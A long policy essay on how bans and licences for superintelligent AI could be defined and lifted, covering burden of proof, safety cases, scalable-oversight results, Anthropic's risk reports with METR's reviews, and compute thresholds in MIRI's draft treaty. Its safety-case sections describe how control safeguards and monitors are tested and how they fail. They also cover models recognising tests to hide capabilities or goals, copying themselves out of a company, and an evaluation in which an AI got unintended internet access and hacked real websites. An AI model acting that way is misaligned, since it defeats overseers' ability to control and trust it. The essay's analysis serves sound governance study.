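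This is a good argument for drawing the line some distance before the danger, much as a speed limit near a school is set below the speed at which drivers lose control. It does not show that these six traits put the line at the right distance. An early line wrongly prohibits more systems to avoid wrongly permitting a few that could be catastrophic, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often systems with a given trait go on to become superintelligent. Self-modification and automated AI research could clearly lead there. Helping to design chemical weapons is dangerous in itself, but a model could be good at chemistry and never improve at anything else, so that trait would fit better in a rule about weapons.

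The first trait, recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, may remain a target for legislation even if the bill fails. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and hoped that some Republicans might support it. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill. But according to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it, so a shorter law would have to add a definition.

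### Defining superintelligence by what it could do to people

A UK bill defines the AI it would ban by the outcome that AI could cause. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The definition, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also create criminal offences, and monitor and restrict the precursors of such systems. Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under control.

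The definition closely matches the danger people fear, so a developer could not evade it by training a dangerous model with less compute. The drawback is that whether a system meets it depends partly on things outside the system. The same model might be able to subvert the authorities in a country with poorly defended computer networks but not in one with good defences. Without anyone changing the model, it could leave the ban because a government improved its security, or fall under the ban because the power grid developed a new weakness.

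It is also hard to prove whether a system could overpower the authorities. Nobody could run the real experiment. A tester can ask a model to plan a takeover in a simulation, but a plan that succeeds there might not work in reality, and a model that fails may not have been trying. What an outcome definition covers therefore depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the government has to prove that a system could overpower the authorities, it may be unable to do so until the system has begun, and the ban would cover almost nothing. If developers have to prove that their systems could not, the ban might cover every capable model.

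The US bill's other definition has a milder form of the problem. To decide whether a system beats people in "most" domains or tasks, someone has to choose the tasks and the people. On a list of 100 tasks, a system that beats an average adult at 80 might beat the best specialist at only 30. With the same test scores, it would be superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second.

One legal objection to outcome definitions is that once a law passes, companies will have their lawyers look for ways around it. A ban on "anything that could cause extinction" leaves those lawyers plenty of room to argue that their client's model couldn't. Drafting will also stall if a lawmaker asks exactly what would be illegal and isn't given compute thresholds and specific capabilities. On this view, campaigners should work out those details before they propose a ban. The US federal ban on assault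 weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, shows the kind of detail needed. It named particular guns, described others by their features, and covered magazines that held more than ten rounds.

Supporters of broad wording reply that a slogan need not contain the whole statute. The public called the 1994 law an assault weapons ban without reciting its list of features. Supporters also argue that the list did not work well, because some of the features mattered more to a rifle's appearance than to its deadliness, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A list of AI capabilities could have similar flaws and leave companies free to build something dangerous that nobody had thought to include. Some supporters therefore want a list with a catch-all, so that any new route to superintelligence is also illegal. They compare this to nuclear weapons, where governments that fear the result do not let a clever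 reading of the rules decide what is allowed.

One weakness of the comparison is that the nuclear rules rest on a physical bottleneck. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, and its absence is good evidence that a country has no bomb. Large data centres could be a similar bottleneck if superintelligence needs enormous training runs. But after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in 2024, university researchers needed only a few months and a few thousand dollars to add similar reasoning to an existing model. If superintelligence comes from a cheap improvement of that kind, inspectors will not reliably catch it by measuring compute or checking a list drawn up beforehand.

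A catch-all is still useful, but it brings back the problem of proof for every system that the list doesn't cover. One solution is to make the developer prove that a model meeting a listed criterion belongs outside the tier, and make the government prove that an unlisted model belongs inside. The EU already divides the burden this way, by presuming that large models qualify based on their compute and keeping the power to designate smaller ones. Both superintelligence bills combine an outcome with precursors, so the legal objection applies less to them than to the campaign language behind them.

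The British government's objection was more general: it said Sobel's bill was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It was answering a letter of 11 September in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, because Parliament gives them little time.

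### Systems already in use

A new rule has to deal with models that companies have already released. Sanders announced the US bill on 3 September, and OpenAI released Astra the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people.

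Whether a model like that counts as superintelligence depends on the wording of the definition. An early summary by Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and included systems that people could "easily" modify to reach that level. On that definition, Brockman's remark comes close to an admission that OpenAI had just released a superintelligence. Accounts of the bill as introduced three weeks later describe systems that exceed human performance, which would leave out a model that only equals it, though the precursor rule might still cover such a model.

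Under a ban on possession, whoever has an existing system bears most of the uncertainty about whether it is banned. A company, or a hospital or university that had downloaded a copy, could be in compliance one day and in breach the next without changing the model. Requiring approval before release does not help with models already on the market. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That could bring a system back into compliance, but only if developers know how to remove a capability and show that it is gone.

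The 1994 weapons law put the burden of proof on the government. Owners could keep the guns and magazines they already lawfully had. Manufacturers had to put serial numbers on new large magazines, and the law presumed that a magazine without one was legal. If someone charged with possessing a large magazine said it was an old one, the government had to prove otherwise. The EU AI Act takes a middle course. Its presumption applies to both old and new models, but companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

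Existing systems should arguably be treated more leniently, because people already depend on them and a wrongful ban does more harm. If that harm were five times as great as for an unreleased system, the 1% threshold derived from the harms of the two kinds of error would rise to 5 / (5 + 99), or about 4.8%. A regulator would then keep an untested system with a 2% chance of being dangerous off the market, but would let the same system stay if it was already there. Existing systems also have a record of use, although a year without incident is weak evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a decade.

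By the same calculation, if lawmakers announce that released models will get easier terms, a developer with a doubtful model gains by releasing it before the deadline, which is contrary to the law's purpose. Setting the cut-off at the announcement date would remove that incentive, but some developers would lose protection for models that were legal when they released them.

Updates make the cut-off harder to apply. A magazine from 1993 stays the same object, but developers retrain and extend their models for months after release. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with part of this problem by treating a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. A modification can add a dangerous capability with far less compute, so a law that protected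 existing models would also need to specify who must prove that an updated model still counts as the old one.

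## What proponents must show to lift a ban on superintelligence

Some proposed bans on superintelligence set no standard of proof for lifting them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make superintelligence permanently illegal, so a company with excellent evidence of safety would have no official to submit it to. The company would have to persuade Congress to change the law, and members of Congress can vote for any reason.

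A conditional ban can be lifted on evidence, so its drafters have to decide what the evidence must show, who submits it and who rules on it. They also have to decide what happens if the evidence stays inconclusive for decades, which seems quite possible for superintelligence. In most proposals, the ban continues. If it instead expired after ten years unless the legislature renewed it, its supporters would have to make their case again every decade.

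### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a conditional ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

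The words "not lifted before" set a minimum for lifting the ban. The ban could stay in place even if proponents met both conditions, because the Statement would not oblige anyone to lift it.

To show that superintelligence "will be done safely", proponents would also need evidence about other developers, computer security and the enforcement of the rules, as well as about their own system. Suppose a laboratory proved that it could build a safe superintelligence if it took five years. If a careless rival was likely to finish in three, scientists could accept the proof and still expect the first superintelligence to be dangerous.

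The Statement does not say who should present this evidence. A company would have the most information, but also a strong incentive to exaggerate. An international laboratory like Miotti's MAGIC would be under less commercial pressure, but it would still be asking for permission to do the work it was created for.

The Statement doesn't name a judge either. Governments could set up a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research, or they could survey researchers. The answer might depend on whom they asked. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute, said in a November 2025 debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball that the judges should be independent experts with no money at stake (transcript in Liron Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). That would exclude most employees of AI companies, who know the most advanced systems best.

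Even unanimous experts might not settle the question. If they all put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, someone would still have to decide whether 2% was safe enough. If half put it at 0.01% and half at 20%, they would have no consensus, and the average, about 10%, would be nobody's estimate.

Public buy-in is a matter of consent. A voter can accept every line of a safety case and still not want superintelligence, and more evidence would not show that voter to be mistaken. Tegmark said in the debate that the first signatories had different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, mainly feared losing control to an AI. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. Even a perfect demonstration of safety would address only Mullen's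 fear.

Evidence can help show that the public has agreed, but even that can be contentious. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents in the organisers' own poll agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark told the debate's audience that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone who did not choose the status quo. A law could instead require a referendum with a fixed majority, but a superintelligence would also affect people in countries that held no vote.

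Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate, because support has to build before experts work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a legislature that wrote the two conditions into law would still have to decide who judges whether they have been met, and by what test.

### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

A developer can show that a system is safe without proving that nothing will go wrong. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that they keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Part of the case would be technical evidence on the model's outputs, internal workings and training. The rest would cover the developer, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans.

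*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. It predicts that developers will move from the first kind toward the last as their systems become more capable.

An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. To support it, testers have to bring out everything the model can do, which may mean retraining a copy to be as dangerous as possible and measuring its abilities. The argument can be convincing for a small model, but it is hopeless for superintelligence, which would presumably be better than people at hacking and deception too.

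In a control argument, proponents accept that the system might try to do harm and rely on the safeguards around it. For example, a weaker model that the developer trusts could check each of the system's actions and pass the suspicious ones to a person. To test the safeguards, a red team plays the part of a hostile system and counts how often its attacks succeed. The result depends on the red team's skill, so if the real system could invent attacks that no human would think of, stopping every human attack would be weak evidence that the safeguards would stop the system.

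One possible remedy is a chain of overseers, in which people check a slightly stronger AI, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work in four simple games. They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess and considered a final system 400 points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to score about 91%. Oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, which included finding a hidden flaw in computer code. Success rates fell further as the gap grew. Tegmark, a co-author, said in the debate that oversight failed 92% of the time even in the most optimistic scenario, a higher failure rate than in any of these results. The games are much simpler than real oversight, so the percentages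 are a poor guide to superintelligence, but the results show how an examiner's weakness can undermine a control argument.

A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even if nothing could stop it from behaving badly. Good behaviour in tests is not enough to establish this, since the system may have recognised the tests. Developers therefore look for evidence inside the model, or train some models to have hidden bad goals and check whether their methods detect those goals. These methods have the best support on weaker models, where people can check the answers by other means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own argument that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

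The last option is deference to AI advisers. If people can no longer follow the evidence, they could rely on advisers that they have good reason to trust. An adviser could build a track record by answering questions whose answers people later learn. But there are no past superintelligences on which to test its judgement, so people would have to assume that its skill and honesty on other questions carried over to judging the proposed system. An adviser weaker than that system would be easier to vet, but the system could also fool it more easily.

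Anthropic has already tried something similar on a small scale, by including a review by its own AI model, Claude, in its report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude raised the concern that developers who know what a test will measure may train for the test. It is encouraging that Claude criticised its developer's argument. But an AI adviser would have to do much more under a ban, where its approval might be the main reason for allowing something irreversible.

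### What went wrong with an aircraft's safety case

Older industries have used safety cases for decades, sometimes badly. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a year or two earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the Nimrod accident. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the aircraft's design for years. The actual safety case left about 40% of the hazards it identified open and roughly 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork.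 He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. Leveson wanted analysts to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

A law that simply tells proponents to prove safety gives them the burden of persuasion and also lets them choose and arrange the evidence. A regulator could compensate by paying a second team, with the same access to the system, to write the case against approval. Proponents would still lose if the evidence was inconclusive, but the regulator would be less likely to mistake a one-sided case for a strong one.

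### How Anthropic's evidence fared with METR

The closest existing equivalent to the case proponents would have to make is a company's assessment of models it already uses. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It counted a model's computation as misaligned if, roughly, the computation could affect what the model did and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

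Anthropic divided the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knew about, possible unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour in many situations, and possible unknown misalignment that appears only in contexts too narrow for testers to have tried. For each part, it considered how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent. Several of Anthropic's claims fit the categories in *Safety Cases*, and Mowshowitz went through them one by one.

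| Anthropic's claim | Kind of argument | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability | Probably true for now, but models that recognise tests could hide such capabilities |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Trustworthiness | Agrees, but finds some of the supporting arguments hard for an outsider to judge |
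| Unknown, severe misalignment in narrow contexts would do little expected harm | Trustworthiness | Probably true, but the case rests mostly on past experience |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control | Sceptical, especially about stopping a future model from copying itself out of the company |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control | Disagrees |
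| The list of threats is sufficient | Completeness of the whole case | Disagrees, because eight listed threats may not represent the unexpected ones |

Anthropic relied partly on monitoring to catch misconduct. Mowshowitz replied that the company had run an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

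The disagreement about pervasive misalignment is over whether safeguards are likely to fail together. If such misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, so its other safeguards may well miss it too. Anthropic made some allowance for errors in its reasoning by rating the overall risk "low" rather than the "very low" that its individual claims implied.

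Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument in METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

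METR therefore accepted the conclusion largely on grounds of inability, the one kind of argument that proponents of superintelligence could not use. They would have to succeed with the kinds that METR found less convincing. METR's review was also fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing.

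Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting its evidence. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development was very low. It had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

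A regulator in METR's position would have had to refuse permission if limited to the applicant's file, but could have granted it if allowed to gather its own evidence. A law that puts the burden of proof on proponents should therefore specify whether the regulator may fill gaps in their case. Some of the helpful evidence also existed only because people were already using the model, and nobody would be using a banned superintelligence.

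Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily remove the uncertainty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data and agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reported that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

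Such secrecy makes "broad scientific consensus" hard to reach, because scientists who can't see the evidence can only decide whether to trust those who have. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI would try to take control. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice if an evaluator has been too friendly. A ban might make this easier, since a company that cannot legally race has less reason to keep secrets from competitors, though the company would still have to keep dangerous details from people willing to break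 the law.

### Ball and Tegmark on proof in advance

Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected in the debate that regulators don't generally require anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities, for example, ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark accepted this and said that AI companies could likewise offer quantitative evidence. As an example, he said that nuclear companies must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 a year. US regulators treat that figure as a goal rather than a strict legal limit.

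The two were closer on this point than they sounded, since keeping a risk below a threshold doesn't require proving that it is zero. Ball's follow-up was harder to answer. He asked what positive statements anyone could make about a system that is general by nature. Engineers know what a turbine is for and how its blades crack, but a superintelligence could do almost anything. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, nobody yet knows which measurements would show that it was under control.

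Ball also worried about how a regulator would use its power. He said he would not be very concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to vote nine to zero that it wasn't. But he worried that a panel of interest groups might block a useful model because it would displace workers. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government. That would drop the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, which allows people to refuse a safe system because of its effect on jobs. Ball fears this, but some of the signatories want it.

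Ball also objected that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If only one approved group may do that, the ban creates a monopoly, which Ball considers dangerous in itself. Supporters of a ban could reply that experiments on weaker systems would provide some of the evidence. They would then have to explain why the results should hold for a much stronger system, and the groups best able to test whether they do might be the ones the ban had stopped.

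These objections rest on a disagreement about when governments should act. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". He told Tegmark that America usually lets people build a technology, handles the early harms through lawsuits and writes standards after gaining some experience. Tegmark thought this had worked for cars but would fail for hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many, and asked who would pay compensation if everyone was dead. Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with such extreme risks. He still doubted that anyone had shown how AI would cause extinction, and he expected companies to hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, had not known what it would do either.

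Tegmark's main analogy was drug approval, in which a company tests its product and independent experts weigh the benefits against the harms. Ball did not want to abolish drug testing, but he thought the system had locked in old assumptions. It looks for average effects in large groups of patients, so it is poorly suited to treatments tailored to one person. The analogy is also weak because a drug trial can begin with a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill, but if a superintelligence escaped during its trial, there might be no way to stop it. Regulators therefore could not simply copy the procedure. Ball's preferred method of learning from experience would have the same problem.

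Tegmark put the burden of proof on companies, while Ball put it on anyone who wanted to regulate them, saying that every top-down system of regulation carries a "high burden of proof". Since the evidence is thin, whichever side had to persuade a neutral judge would lose.

Their estimates of the risk explain much of this disagreement. Ball put the chance that AI would take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%, and Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. These are forecasts for the whole world, but they can stand in for the probability of danger in the formula that compares wrongful permission with wrongful prohibition. At 0.01%, a ban is worthwhile only if wrongful permission is more than 9,999 times as bad as wrongful prohibition. At 90%, a ban is worthwhile if wrongful prohibition is less than nine times as bad as wrongful permission. Ball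 and Tegmark could therefore agree on how bad each mistake would be and still disagree about the ban.

Other critics think the conditions could never be met. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that the Statement "functionally encodes a permanent ban" because neither condition has a clear test. On this view, the debate would eventually shift from evidence to whether superintelligence is a good thing at all. The criticism is fair if nobody can describe evidence that would be enough, but weaker if that evidence is merely unavailable today, since someone might be able to produce it later.

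Drafters of a ban could list in advance the results that would count toward lifting it. For instance, they might require that detection methods find bad goals that outside teams have deliberately planted in a series of increasingly capable models. A proponent who failed the test would then know why. Such a list would not help those who want a permanent ban, who would do better to ask for one openly.

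### Irreversible harm in international law

A similar argument has arisen in environmental law. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an old case and stop France from testing nuclear weapons under two Pacific atolls. The court refused by twelve votes to three because its earlier judgment was about atmospheric tests.

Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, pointing out that a country complaining of irreversible damage may struggle to prove its case because the other side has most of the information. In his view, environmental law dealt with this through the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious threat before the science is certain. On that reasoning, once New Zealand had made a plausible initial case, France would have to show that the tests were safe. This would work like a rebuttable presumption, triggered in part by the possibility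 of irreversible harm.

The court took a different view in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina had complained that a paper pulp mill in Uruguay was polluting the river on their border, and argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill would do no significant damage. The court accepted that such an approach might help in interpreting the two countries' treaty, but said it did not operate as "a reversal of the burden of proof". Argentina had to prove the allegation because it had made it, and it failed to do so. The court did find that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult.

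The court still expected Uruguay to cooperate by providing the evidence it had, and held that international law requires an environmental impact assessment before a project that may cause significant harm across a border. In effect, the builder had to produce information and the objector had to persuade the court. A similar split for AI would require developers to study and disclose the risks of superintelligence, but would let them proceed if the results were inconclusive.

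The facts of *Pulp Mills* make it a poor guide to irreversible harm. The mill had been running for more than two years by the time of the judgment, so both countries could measure its effect on the water, and Uruguay could have tightened the controls if the readings were bad. Weeramantry's reasoning fits superintelligence better, but it is one judge's dissent. The *Pulp Mills* court was also interpreting a particular treaty, and nothing in that treaty shifted the burden of proof. States that want proponents of superintelligence to prove its safety can write a treaty that does shift it. After *Pulp Mills*, they would be unwise to rely on the word "precautionary" alone. The treaty would need to explicitly place the burden of persuasion on proponents and set the standard of proof.

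## What a licence applicant must show about compute and capability

A licence applicant usually has an easier case to make than a company that wants a ban on superintelligence lifted, but how much easier depends on what the licence limits. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use, but nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains one of the most detailed licensing procedures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause a catastrophe, published the draft in November 2025.

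### The approval procedure in MIRI's draft treaty

Under the draft, anyone could carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not take those copies back, but they could try to stop people from making them much stronger.

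Before a training run that needs approval, the host country's government would send a report to an international technical body. The report would include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. The body could ask for more documents, and could refuse the run if its staff did not get enough access to the data.

Inspectors from the United States and China, on site at the data centre, would then both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and could pause the run if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

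MIRI's draft puts the burden of proof on the applicant but sets no standard of proof. Either country's inspectors may withhold approval without giving a reason, so an American company could submit perfect paperwork and still have its run blocked because of a trade dispute. The draft presumably allows this because the two governments do not trust each other and each wants a veto. Applicants could rely on the rules if the draft required inspectors to approve any run that met a published list of conditions.

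The technical body could also make exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, unless the United States or China objected. These projects could get a presumption of approval between the two thresholds, or permission to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The decision would depend far more on whether the activity was safe than on the size of the run.

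### How to estimate the compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the training compute of some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust the parameters.

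| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Status under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

To stay within the limit, the developer of the largest model would have to train it on about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

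The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Putting the larger number into the formula would give about 20 times the true figure of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors could check the estimate against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and the share of peak speed they achieve. For example, 200 Nvidia H100 chips working at half their peak speed would finish the 7-billion-parameter run in about ten days. If the chips were in use for 40 days, the developer might have trained a model with four times the declared compute, or the chips might have spent much of the time waiting for data, and the developer has the records that would show which happened.

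Outsiders often cannot calculate how much compute a model used. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models have no published compute figure. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, and another 126 that might be above it.

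Even the developer's own figure is approximate. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, partly because companies may have to make them before training ends. If MIRI's draft used the same margin, the largest allowed run would depend on who had the burden of proof. A developer that had to show its run was under 10^24 FLOP could plan for at most about 7.7 × 10^23, since a run 30% larger would reach the limit. If inspectors had to show it was over, the developer could report up to about 1.4 × 10^24 before the inspectors could be sure.

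### Which computation counts

Developers and regulators could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what to include. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a large one, is probably the hardest case. Suppose a developer has a 70-billion-parameter model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The developer uses the model to generate a trillion tokens of text, which takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and trains a 1-billion-parameter model on that text.

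| What the rule counts | Compute of the small model (FLOP) | Status under MIRI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the small model's own training | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
| Also the writing of the text | About 1.5 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Also the training of the large model | About 6.4 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

The first row seems to follow from MIRI's draft, which defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. The second follows from the European Commission's rules, which count the compute used to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the large model. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025), a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, also counts the compute used to train the large model.

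The first rule lets a developer transfer much of a prohibited model's ability to another model while declaring almost no compute. The second sends the case to an inspector, which seems the best of the three options, although a developer could avoid it by publishing the text first. The third could forbid a tiny and fairly weak model because of the compute used to train its teacher.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that score well, raises a similar question about which compute counts. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of attempts and trains on the best tenth, the writing takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the training takes 4.2 × 10^21. The run needs approval only if the writing counts too. It probably would in the EU, because the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities,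 including the compute used to produce discarded samples. The compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts would not count.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for counting only the compute used in the first main phase of training, because later phases were small by comparison and hard to measure, since other companies often carried them out. The only exception it identified was a small robotics model whose later training used about twice as much compute as the first phase. The argument is weaker now that reinforcement learning, a later phase, has become a major part of how companies train reasoning models.

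A developer could also split one large run into many small ones. MIRI's draft limits each run, and its main articles give no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would total 9 × 10^23, yet none would need a report if inspectors treated them separately. The draft's hardware limits would slow this down, because nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and those chips would need nearly two years for the hundred runs. A simple fix would be to count all the compute that has ever gone into a model's parameters, as the European Commission does when a developer merges existing models or starts from one.

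Further training of an old model would then need its own rule, because the model's total compute would already be over the limit. MIRI's figure of 10^23 FLOP is strict. For DeepSeek-R1, it is about 2.5% of the compute used to train the original model, while the EU's rule for modified models sets the threshold at about a third.

It is also unclear whether the compute used in failed attempts should count. Under Aguirre's rules, a company that trained ten models and had a person pick the best would count only that one. MIRI's definition expressly includes large searches that train many versions to find the best settings, so all ten would probably count. Companies will choose whichever method adds the least to their compute total under the rules, so a treaty needs to settle these cases before anyone applies for a licence.

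### Why capability limits are harder to meet

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they settled for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Developers can predict some things about a model from its training compute. Heim and Koessler describe scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used in the first phase of training. In 2023, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. But a developer cannot tell from a model's text-prediction score whether it will be able to find security flaws or help with a virus.

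The relationship between compute and capability also differs between models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* cites a training method that cut the number of parameters by 68% on average without making the models worse at recognising images. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, which needed less than half that, was much better at mathematics than GPT-4.

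An applicant that must show in advance that a model will stay below a capability limit can only offer a forecast, and the standard of proof determines whether that forecast is good enough. Suppose the law forbids models that score more than 75 on a test of hacking ability. The developer forecasts a score of 60, and its past forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 7% chance of exceeding the limit. The developer would get its licence if the law required 90% confidence that the model will stay within the limit, but not if it required 95%.

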